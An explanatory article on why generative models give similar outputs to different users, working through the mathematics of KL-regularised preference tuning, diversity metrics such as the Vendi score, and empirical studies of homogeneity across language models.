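# Why generative models give different users similar outputs, and what it takes to fit outputs to individual intent

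## What it means for outputs to be too similar

Generative models produce text, pictures, code or page designs in response to a written request, called a prompt. Researchers have found that their outputs are often more alike than one would expect from the prompts. A model may give much the same answer when it runs the same prompt again, its answer may barely change when the prompt does, and competing models may produce the same ideas. When a single model concentrates on one or a few of the answers it could give, this is commonly called mode collapse.

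A mortgage lender might ask a model for a web page where borrowers enter their details, check their eligibility and move on to the next step. A music school might ask for a page where parents do much the same to enrol a child. The two share a goal, but they have different customers, different content and presumably different ideas of how their page should feel. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models eighty pairs of requests like this and found that a model's two designs were far more alike than the two that human designers made. Either page might be perfectly usable, but its design reflects little about who asked for it.

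### A model as a distribution over outputs

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output y for a given prompt x, and each run draws one output from this distribution, written P(Y | X = x). A language model does this by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picking one, appending it and repeating. Many image generators instead start from random noise, so a new seed gives a new picture, but the prompt still sets the distribution from which the picture is drawn.

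Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks each token. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If "river" has probability 0.8 and "weaver" 0.2 at T = 1, their probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Near T = 0, the model picks the likelier word almost every time. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.9, the model picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

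Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, point out that temperature never changes which token is most likely, and that high values tend to produce incoherent text. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 0.6 and 0.95. The lower temperature by itself makes outputs more alike, so comparing figures from the two studies requires checking the settings.

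Training shapes the distribution in stages. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released checkpoints from every stage. The first stage produces a base model, which learns only to predict text, in this case about six trillion tokens of it. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the resulting distribution matches the text the model learned from. A base model will continue a document, but it has not been trained to follow instructions.

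Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering was trained on about 2.3 million of them. Preference tuning then trains the model to produce outputs that human or AI raters prefer. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices and then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Olmo 3's developers used DPO, with roughly 200,000 pairs for the reasoning version. Both methods penalise departures from the model as it was before preference tuning. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

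A base model is trained to match the distribution of text that people write. Later training stages use far less data, but they have a different aim. If they reward only the quality of each answer, a model that always gives the same good answer scores as well as one that gives several different good answers.

### Three kinds of sameness

Complaints that "everything looks the same" run together three quantities that can move separately.

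Per-prompt diversity is how much a model's outputs differ when the same prompt is run many times. Jiang and colleagues call the lack of it intra-model repetition. Rewording the request does little to avoid this repetition. When they worded a request for a metaphor involving time in five different ways, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used a river in all five responses.

Responsiveness to the prompt is how much the outputs change when the request changes. It can be missing when models give advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, took 1,280 personal situations from Reddit and sorted human and model replies by approach: supportive, constructively challenging, practical, and two unhelpful types. Human replies varied with the situation, and 46.2% were supportive. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91.3% and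 99.8%. A language model did the sorting, and using a different one changed the size of the gap but not its direction. The human replies may not be the best advice, but it would be odd if nearly all of those people needed the same approach.

Inter-model homogeneity is similarity between different models' outputs for the same prompt. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". This matters to someone who consults several models hoping for a second opinion.

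A small example with numbers helps to keep the quantities apart. Four users send four different prompts, all equally likely. There are four possible designs, and each suits exactly one prompt. Write X for the prompt and Y for the design. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures, in bits, how widely the designs spread over all the requests together. It is 0 if one design takes everything and log₂ 4 = 2 if all four are equally common. It splits exactly into two parts:

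H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much one can learn about the prompt from the design, so it represents responsiveness. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how much designs vary for a given prompt, which is per-prompt diversity. Three models that behave very differently score as follows.

| What the model does | H(Y) | I(X;Y) | H(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the same design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
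| Returns the one fitting design for each prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks a design at random | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the model with a fitting design for each prompt serves its users, yet it returns the same design every time it gets the same prompt. Anyone who ran it fifty times on a single prompt would conclude that it had collapsed completely. The random model would pass that test, but it gives users the right design only one time in four, which is no better on average than returning the same page to everybody.

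Mutual information does not measure fit, though. A model that reliably gave each user a neighbour's design would also score I(X;Y) = 2, so responsiveness is necessary but not sufficient for serving these four people. The equation also does not measure inter-model homogeneity. Two copies of the fitting model would produce identical outputs without harming these users, whereas two models stuck on different single designs would differ from each other even though neither responds to the user.

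Diversity scores often measure only total spread, H(Y), which does not distinguish the fitting model from the random one. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two sets of images from the image generator DALL·E 3. One set has many breeds of dog and bird under similar prompts, and the other has the same dog and the same bird in various scenes that the prompts asked for. The older scores rate the second set as more diverse, although its variety came from the prompts. The paper applies the split above to measures of similarity between outputs, and its score for the model's own contribution is higher for the set with many breeds.

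### What a prompt leaves out

Each prompt in the example has one right design, but real prompts rarely do. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, so that several valid but mutually inconsistent outputs remain possible. They illustrate this with instructions for a travel assistant that cover tone and budget but not visas or the weather.

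Even a detailed request can allow many different outputs. Rusia and colleagues wrote a request for a screen where a clinic's administrator assigns roles to staff, and specified the navigation, colours, type sizes and components. They could still list 51 distinct layouts that a competent designer might defend. When they gave conventional layouts more weight, the entropy was 5.35 bits, close to the 5.67 bits it would be if all 51 were equally likely. The weights came from a language model's judgement of what is conventional, so the entropy is an illustration rather than a measurement of what designers do.

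When a prompt doesn't specify something, such as a page's layout, the model still has to choose, and it tends to use its default. Defaults are often good. Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, and in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as a weather warning. Defaults also change without notice. Between two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

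A default does least harm when the user can easily override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products and switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability (the ability to adopt a different perspective when instructed) and note that neither implies the other. But users can override a default only if they can see that there was a choice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on underspecified versions of short Python problems. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten sampled programs behaved indistinguishably. A user who ran one of those prompts ten times to check for ambiguity would have concluded that there was none.

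If the four users in the four-prompt example type identical words but want different designs, X no longer varies. I(X;Y) is then zero for every possible model, and no model can have a first-try success rate above one in four. Variety helps here, because a model that shows each user all four designs gives everyone one that fits, while a model that always produces the same design fails three of the users however often they retry. The alternative is to find the information the prompt lacks, by asking a question or by drawing on a profile or past choices. Personalisation, which makes outputs depend on who the user is, can succeed without any per-prompt diversity.

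### Measuring similarity, and when it is a fault

Real outputs, unlike designs in a toy example, can be partly alike, and researchers mostly use embeddings to measure how similar they are. An embedding model turns a text or picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that items with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity score, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the items are unrelated. Averaging the score over all pairs in a set of outputs measures how similar the set is overall.

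That figure means little without a baseline for how similar answers would be if there were no collapse. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. A score of 0.75 is therefore far above what unrelated prompts produce, but only slightly above what different ideas produce when the prompt is the same.

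In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted ecologists' counts of species to measure the effective number of distinct outputs in a set, based on how similar the outputs are to each other. For n outputs with pairwise similarities in an n × n table K, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n. It is 1 when all outputs are identical and n when they have nothing in common. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4. Ninety identical outputs plus ten copies of an unrelated one give the same nonzero eigenvalues and the same score, so the score alone cannot be used to tell how the outputs in a set are grouped. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt from Olmo 3, and the effective number of distinct answers was roughly 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 after full post-training.

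Another way to measure similarity is to label the ideas in outputs instead of comparing vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 metaphors about time, from fifteen models, and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all the answers, but that figure is inflated by 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, it was 1.86.

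Counting distinct words and phrases is easier than any of this, but it can mislead. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 became more varied in wording but less varied in content during post-training. Its phrase-variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of difference with human judgments. Eleven annotators marked 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. Vocabulary differences correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78. Judgments by language models that had instructions on what counts as a difference for each type of task correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small, but its results fit the common-sense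 view that what counts as different depends on the task.

Jain and colleagues distinguish eight types of task on that basis. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, and every user should get it every time. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many right answers, and a model that always picks the same one has collapsed, though harmlessly. A mathematics problem can be solved in different ways but has one result. Stories and advice leave the most room for variation. Encyclopaedic questions are difficult because accounts of why Isaac Newton is famous may differ in emphasis but not in their facts, and a model under pressure to vary its answers could misrepresent history.

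## What the mathematics of preference tuning predicts

RLHF and DPO optimize an objective that has a single best solution, with a one-line formula. The solution depends on the raters' choices, the reference model (the model that tuning starts from) and the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. These are enough to calculate how much variety a perfectly tuned model would have, without sampling any outputs.

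### From raters' choices to a tuned model

Raters usually compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of such choices from 1952, assumes that each output has a score r, called its reward, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

Raters split evenly when the gap is zero and choose the better output 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. Conversely, if a share p of raters choose y₁, the gap that fits their choices is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can answer a request for a drink with coffee or tea. If 60% of raters prefer the coffee answer, the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

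Xiao and colleagues prove that when a model is trained on reward alone, the best policy is to give the same top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. If several answers tie for the top score, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that every way of dividing probability among them is equally good, so the division the model learns depends on the training procedure.

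RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty. For each prompt, it looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E is over outputs drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is zero if the tuned model matches the reference model π_ref and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient β sets the price of divergence.

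The solution takes three steps. First, write the whole objective as one sum:

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Next, define a new distribution π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Finally, put that expression for r into the sum. The reference model cancels, which leaves

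β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to matching this target distribution (*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, 2026). DPO has the same optimum when the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the outputs they compare come from a fixed source, and the language model can represent any distribution (*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, 2026). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets up the same reward and penalty for image generators, so the mathematics isn't specific to text.

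### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

Dividing the optimum for one output by the optimum for another removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this ratio. If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, their odds after tuning are exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap in reward. A gap of 0.1 means that raters were close to indifferent, with 52.5% preferring one output. Yet at β = 0.02 the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the tuned model gives the preferred output 99.3% of the time. For the same gap, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1, but they exceed 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value.

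When two outputs earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and they keep the odds they had in the reference model. Suppose a reference model gives a conventional page layout a probability of 0.90, an equally good but unusual layout 0.01, and bad layouts the remaining 0.09. Tuning can remove the bad layouts, which leaves the good ones at about 0.989 and 0.011. Someone who wanted the unusual layout would still see it only about once in 91 attempts, and lowering β further would not help. This case matters for mathematics and programming, where correct answers often all earn the same reward.

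When one output has a higher reward but another is more likely under the reference model, β determines which is more likely after tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one output has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely after tuning if β is about 0.132, and the higher-reward output becomes more likely as β falls below that value. It is 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and around ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01. Keeping β high can preserve both outputs, but the model then also keeps more of the reference model's bad outputs.

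GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a training run can lose variety by reaching its target distribution, because that target is often concentrated on one kind of answer. A common explanation instead attributes the loss to the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse form, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is said to settle on one peak of a distribution, and the forward form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this belief to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks if the target has them. They also derive the optimum for a forward penalty, where equally rewarded outputs again keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

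There is some disagreement about which term is to blame. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. Splitting the penalty in two helps to settle this:

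−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The first part is the entropy of the tuned model, so it rewards variety. The second rewards outputs that the reference model finds likely. Without any penalty, the model would put all its probability on the top-scoring output, so the pressure to concentrate must come from the reward. But Slocum and colleagues point out that a single coefficient, β, controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from its starting point also lowers the reward for variety.

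*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is that the exponential is never zero, so every output that was possible under the reference model remains possible at the optimum. This is correct, but a user will never see an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³. The two papers agree about the mathematics but use "collapse" to mean different things.

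### When raters reward familiarity

Equally good answers keep their reference odds only if raters score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, consider what happens if raters also like text for being familiar. They use the reference model's own log-probability as a stand-in for familiarity and write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives exp(α log π_ref/β), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The tuned model is therefore

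π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

If three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β = 4, the exponent is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power and dividing by the sum of the results gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Without the bias, the probabilities would have stayed the same. The bias raises the chance that two independent users receive the same joke from 38% to 85%.

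This is the same arithmetic as lowering the temperature to 0.2, except that it applies to whole outputs instead of single tokens. It is also permanent, because the sharpened distribution becomes the model's distribution at a temperature of 1. The derivation only requires raters to favor the familiar joke when two jokes are otherwise equally good, and such ties are common in creative work.

It is less clear how much sharpening to expect from real raters. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, which would suggest an exponent of about 7 when β = 0.1. However, they fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the per-token average, the formula's α is the fitted value divided by the answer's length, and the exponent for answers of 100 tokens would be about 1.06. Any positive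 α implies some sharpening, but the amount depends on which measure of familiarity raters respond to.

### One reward for users who disagree

Now suppose users' tastes differ. 60% always prefer design A, 40% always prefer design B, and the prompt gives no hint of who is asking. A reward model that takes only the prompt and the design as input has to fit everyone's choices with a single gap d, the reward for A minus the reward for B. Its training loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a user prefers A. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln 1.5.

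The reward model correctly predicts that A wins 60% of comparisons. Tuning then divides the reward gap by β. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time. In general, odds of p/(1 − p) among raters become (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) in the model. With equal reference probabilities, A's share of outputs is as follows:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
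|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues derive the same result and report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end of that range, if 51% of people prefer one design, the tuned model will rarely produce the other.

If users look at only one output, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A proportional model, which gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Variety helps users who try again. In five attempts, a user who prefers B has a 92% chance of seeing it from the proportional model, compared with 8% from the model tuned at β = 0.1.

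A reward that depends on the user removes the dilemma. Write u for the user, and the optimum becomes

π*(y|x,u) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,u,y)/β)

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version of this in which each type of person follows a Bradley-Terry model with its own reward. In the example, if users always chose the same design, their group's fitted gap would grow towards infinity. If they chose their favourite 90% of the time, which is more realistic, the gap within each group would be ln 9. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of that group's design would then be 9¹⁰, or more than three billion to one, so users would almost always get the design they like.

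The sharpening is stronger than before, but each user's outputs now concentrate on what that user prefers. Someone who reran the prompt from one account would see no variety, while the outputs across all accounts would split 60 to 40. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a version of the earlier four-user example with two types of user. In that version, any fixed distribution satisfies half of the users on average, and a policy that knows each user's type satisfies everyone.

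### What comparisons hide

The 60–40 example treats every user's preference as equally strong. Comparisons encourage this assumption because they record which output someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, most users of a college admissions assistant come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns not to mention them.

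In an invented example, 80% of users are high-income students and the rest are low-income. Mentioning grants makes an answer 1 unit less useful to each high-income student and 10 units more useful to each low-income student, so it raises average usefulness by 1.2 units (−0.8 + 2). But raters vote four to one against mentioning grants, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model mentions them in about one in a million answers.

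With more than two options, the majority's first choice doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats another. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three designs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Design A beats each rival 60–40, so its average is 0.6. Design B loses to A 40–60 but beats C every time, so its average is 0.7. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, but at β = 0.1 the tuned model produces it about 95% of the time and so rarely produces A or C.

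*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later work that avoids Borda counting by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss so that the learned ranking respects pairwise majorities. In the example, this would replace B with A, so different users would lose out, but the outputs would be no more varied.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons lead to the ranking by average usefulness if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. But no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that ranking, even with unlimited data. In the grants case, for example, the votes would be the same if low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, and mentioning the grants would then do harm on average.

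Brodkey and colleagues describe a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that quantifies the possible loss. It assumes that usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and that a user's chance of choosing the better option follows a Bradley-Terry curve of steepness k. In the worst case, the best fixed distribution of answers is (k/2)(eᵏ + 1)/(eᵏ − 1) times as useful as the one learned from comparisons. This factor is 1.08 for k = 1 and 5 for k = 10. The guarantee is weaker when raters are more consistent, because their choices contain less information about how much better one option is. If a rater sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, the two are probably close in usefulness, but a rater who always picks the better one could be responding to a small difference or a large one.

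*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats the same problem in terms of groups. It shows that fitting one reward to everybody recovers the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by how often each group appears. It also proves that the gap between the shared reward and a group's own reward is at least ε(1 − η)/4D, where η is the group's share of the raters, D limits the size of the reward model's features, and ε measures how much further the group's preferences are from a comparison group's than the next furthest group's are. This minimum gap is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. The paper calls a related bound on the tuned model an impossibility result, but the bound only rules out a single model that is ideal for every group. It doesn't show that a minority gets nothing, and it applies only where ε is positive.

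Their experiment comes closer to showing the latter. In a set of film reviews, most of the simulated raters preferred positive sentiment and a minority preferred brevity. The tuned model wrote very positive text without regard to length. A review can be both short and positive, so the two preferences did not conflict, and averaging them doesn't seem enough to explain the result.

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group. With designs A and B, that would mean producing each one half the time. As long as everyone gets the same distribution of designs, raising the minority's success rate from almost nothing to 50% would lower the overall rate from about 60% to 50%.

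Siththaranjan and colleagues detect hidden context by training a model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, then calculating how much of the variation in scores depends on the output itself. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labels. A low share is a warning that raters were judging by different standards, but one can't tell from it which user has which standard.

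### How far real training departs from the formula

The least realistic assumption behind the 98% figure for the majority's design is that the reference model gives both designs equal probability. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model makes B nine times as likely as A. At β = 1, the tuned model produces A only 14% of the time, so the reference model outweighs the majority. At β = 0.1, the share is 87%. Xiao and colleagues regard this influence of the reference model as a bias in its own right, and show that it persists with a perfect reward model and with a wide family of alternatives to the KL penalty. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model typically assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

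Ideas may also be a better unit to count than exact texts. Users care whether a metaphor compares time to a river, however it is worded. An idea's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, so the tuned odds between two ideas are their reference odds times the ratio of their average exp(r/β), where each average is over the reference model's wordings of that idea. When β is small, the highest-scoring wordings dominate that average, so an idea with a few excellent wordings can become more likely than one whose wordings are reliably good. A model can also keep producing the same idea while varying its wording.

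The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, which real training may never reach. Stopping early leaves the model closer to its starting point, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, although the target stays the same. But training can also overshoot. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. The optimum keeps the original odds between the two numbers, but across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 cannot have been at the optimum, because equal rewards never make the less likely answer more likely, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

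*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two independent outputs are identical, and divides the difference between a tuned model and human answers into two parts. The first is the distance from the tuned model to the optimum, which reflects limited data and imperfect training. The second is the distance from the optimum to the human answers, which would remain even with perfect training. This division is always valid, but it does not determine how large either part is for a given model. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers, because that depends on the reward, the reference model and which humans are used for comparison.

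A value of β means little by itself, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The calculations above put rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the gap between two outputs' rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other, but rewards from real models are often not on that scale. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit their training data, and suggest that β may partly correct for this. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 could therefore be sharpening their models' output distributions by very different amounts.

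The votes are also ambiguous in a more basic way. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always prefer A, or that everybody slightly prefers A and chooses inconsistently. If each person supplies only one comparison, the two cases produce identical data, the same fitted reward and the same tuned model. In the first case the model neglects 40% of its users, while in the second it gives everyone the better answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps by filtering out random error. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may be such error. The harm from the majority effect therefore depends on why raters disagree, and standard preference data rarely contains enough repeated judgments from the same person to find out.

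The prompt often gives some hint of who is asking, so assuming that it gives none can be too pessimistic. People may mention that they are writing for children, for example, and an ordinary reward model can use that. Brodkey and colleagues add that services with accounts have custom instructions, settings and stored memories. Such information helps only as far as it predicts what the user wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it is unrelated to preferences, a policy that uses it has no better worst-case guarantee than one that ignores it.

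Even if every assumption held, the formula would apply to one prompt and one model at a time. It can explain why a lender who reruns a request keeps getting the same page, but not why a music school gets that page too, because each prompt has its own optimum. For the designs to match, the reference model or the reward would have to favour the same design for both businesses. The typicality bias might do this if one layout is the most familiar for almost any kind of page, but that claim about layouts and raters doesn't follow from the formula.

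Sharpening makes different models more alike if they already have the same most likely output, and less alike if they don't. In the earlier example, a model told three jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a second model starts from 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the two tell the same joke 37% of the time. Raising both sets of probabilities to the fifth power, as the typicality bias did above, increases this to 72%. Swapping the second model's first two starting probabilities makes the models' most likely jokes differ, and tuning then reduces agreement from 35% to 26%.

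## How similar language models' answers are to the same open-ended question

The formula for preference tuning shows why a model's answers might concentrate, but not how concentrated real models' answers are or whether different companies' models settle on the same ones. Measuring this requires many answers from many models, plus a baseline estimate of how similar the answers would be without any collapse. Researchers have found the baseline much harder to obtain than the answers.

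### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to pick out the open-ended queries, meaning those with many valid answers, which left 26,070. More than half are requests for creative writing, and others are for ideas, explanations or advice. In their experiments they used a test set of 100 queries. Three people judged each one, and in 89% of cases a majority considered it open-ended.

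Every model answered each query 50 times, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers in each set. For the 25 models that the paper presents in detail, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets. The share was about 70% across all of the more than 70 models, which include many small ones whose answers vary more. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the share rises from 24% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 66% at 7 billion and 74% at 72 billion. Jiang and colleagues did not measure quality, and some of the small models' extra variety may be error rather than better ideas.

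Answers were only slightly less similar when a query left more room for different answers. Similarity averaged 0.800 for queries that at least one judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

Switching to another company's model makes the answers only slightly less similar. Among the 25 models, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.88 to each other and 0.81 to answers from DeepSeek-V3.

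Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This is weak evidence that different models give similar answers, since these two come from the same developer. Short answers are also more likely to match than long ones. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would often give identical answers too.

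*Artificial Hivemind* also pools all 1,250 answers to a query from the 25 models and finds the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22, so the models' answers are partly mixed. Nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

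These tests all repeat an identical prompt, but two users rarely type the same words. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 reword 30 of the queries in four ways each and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a rewording. Two people who ask for the same thing in different words can thus expect answers almost as similar as one person would get by repeating a prompt.

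The test rules out incidental differences in phrasing as a source of much variety, but it does not show that models ignore what users want. The rewordings were meant to keep the meaning, and users generally want consistent answers when only the phrasing changes. The experiment did not compare requests that differ in substance, such as those from a mortgage lender and a music school.

### What the scores should be compared with

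Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. For theirs, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole collection, and the pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that almost anything would look homogeneous by comparison, because most of these pairs answer different prompts. One of their examples pairs an introduction to an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

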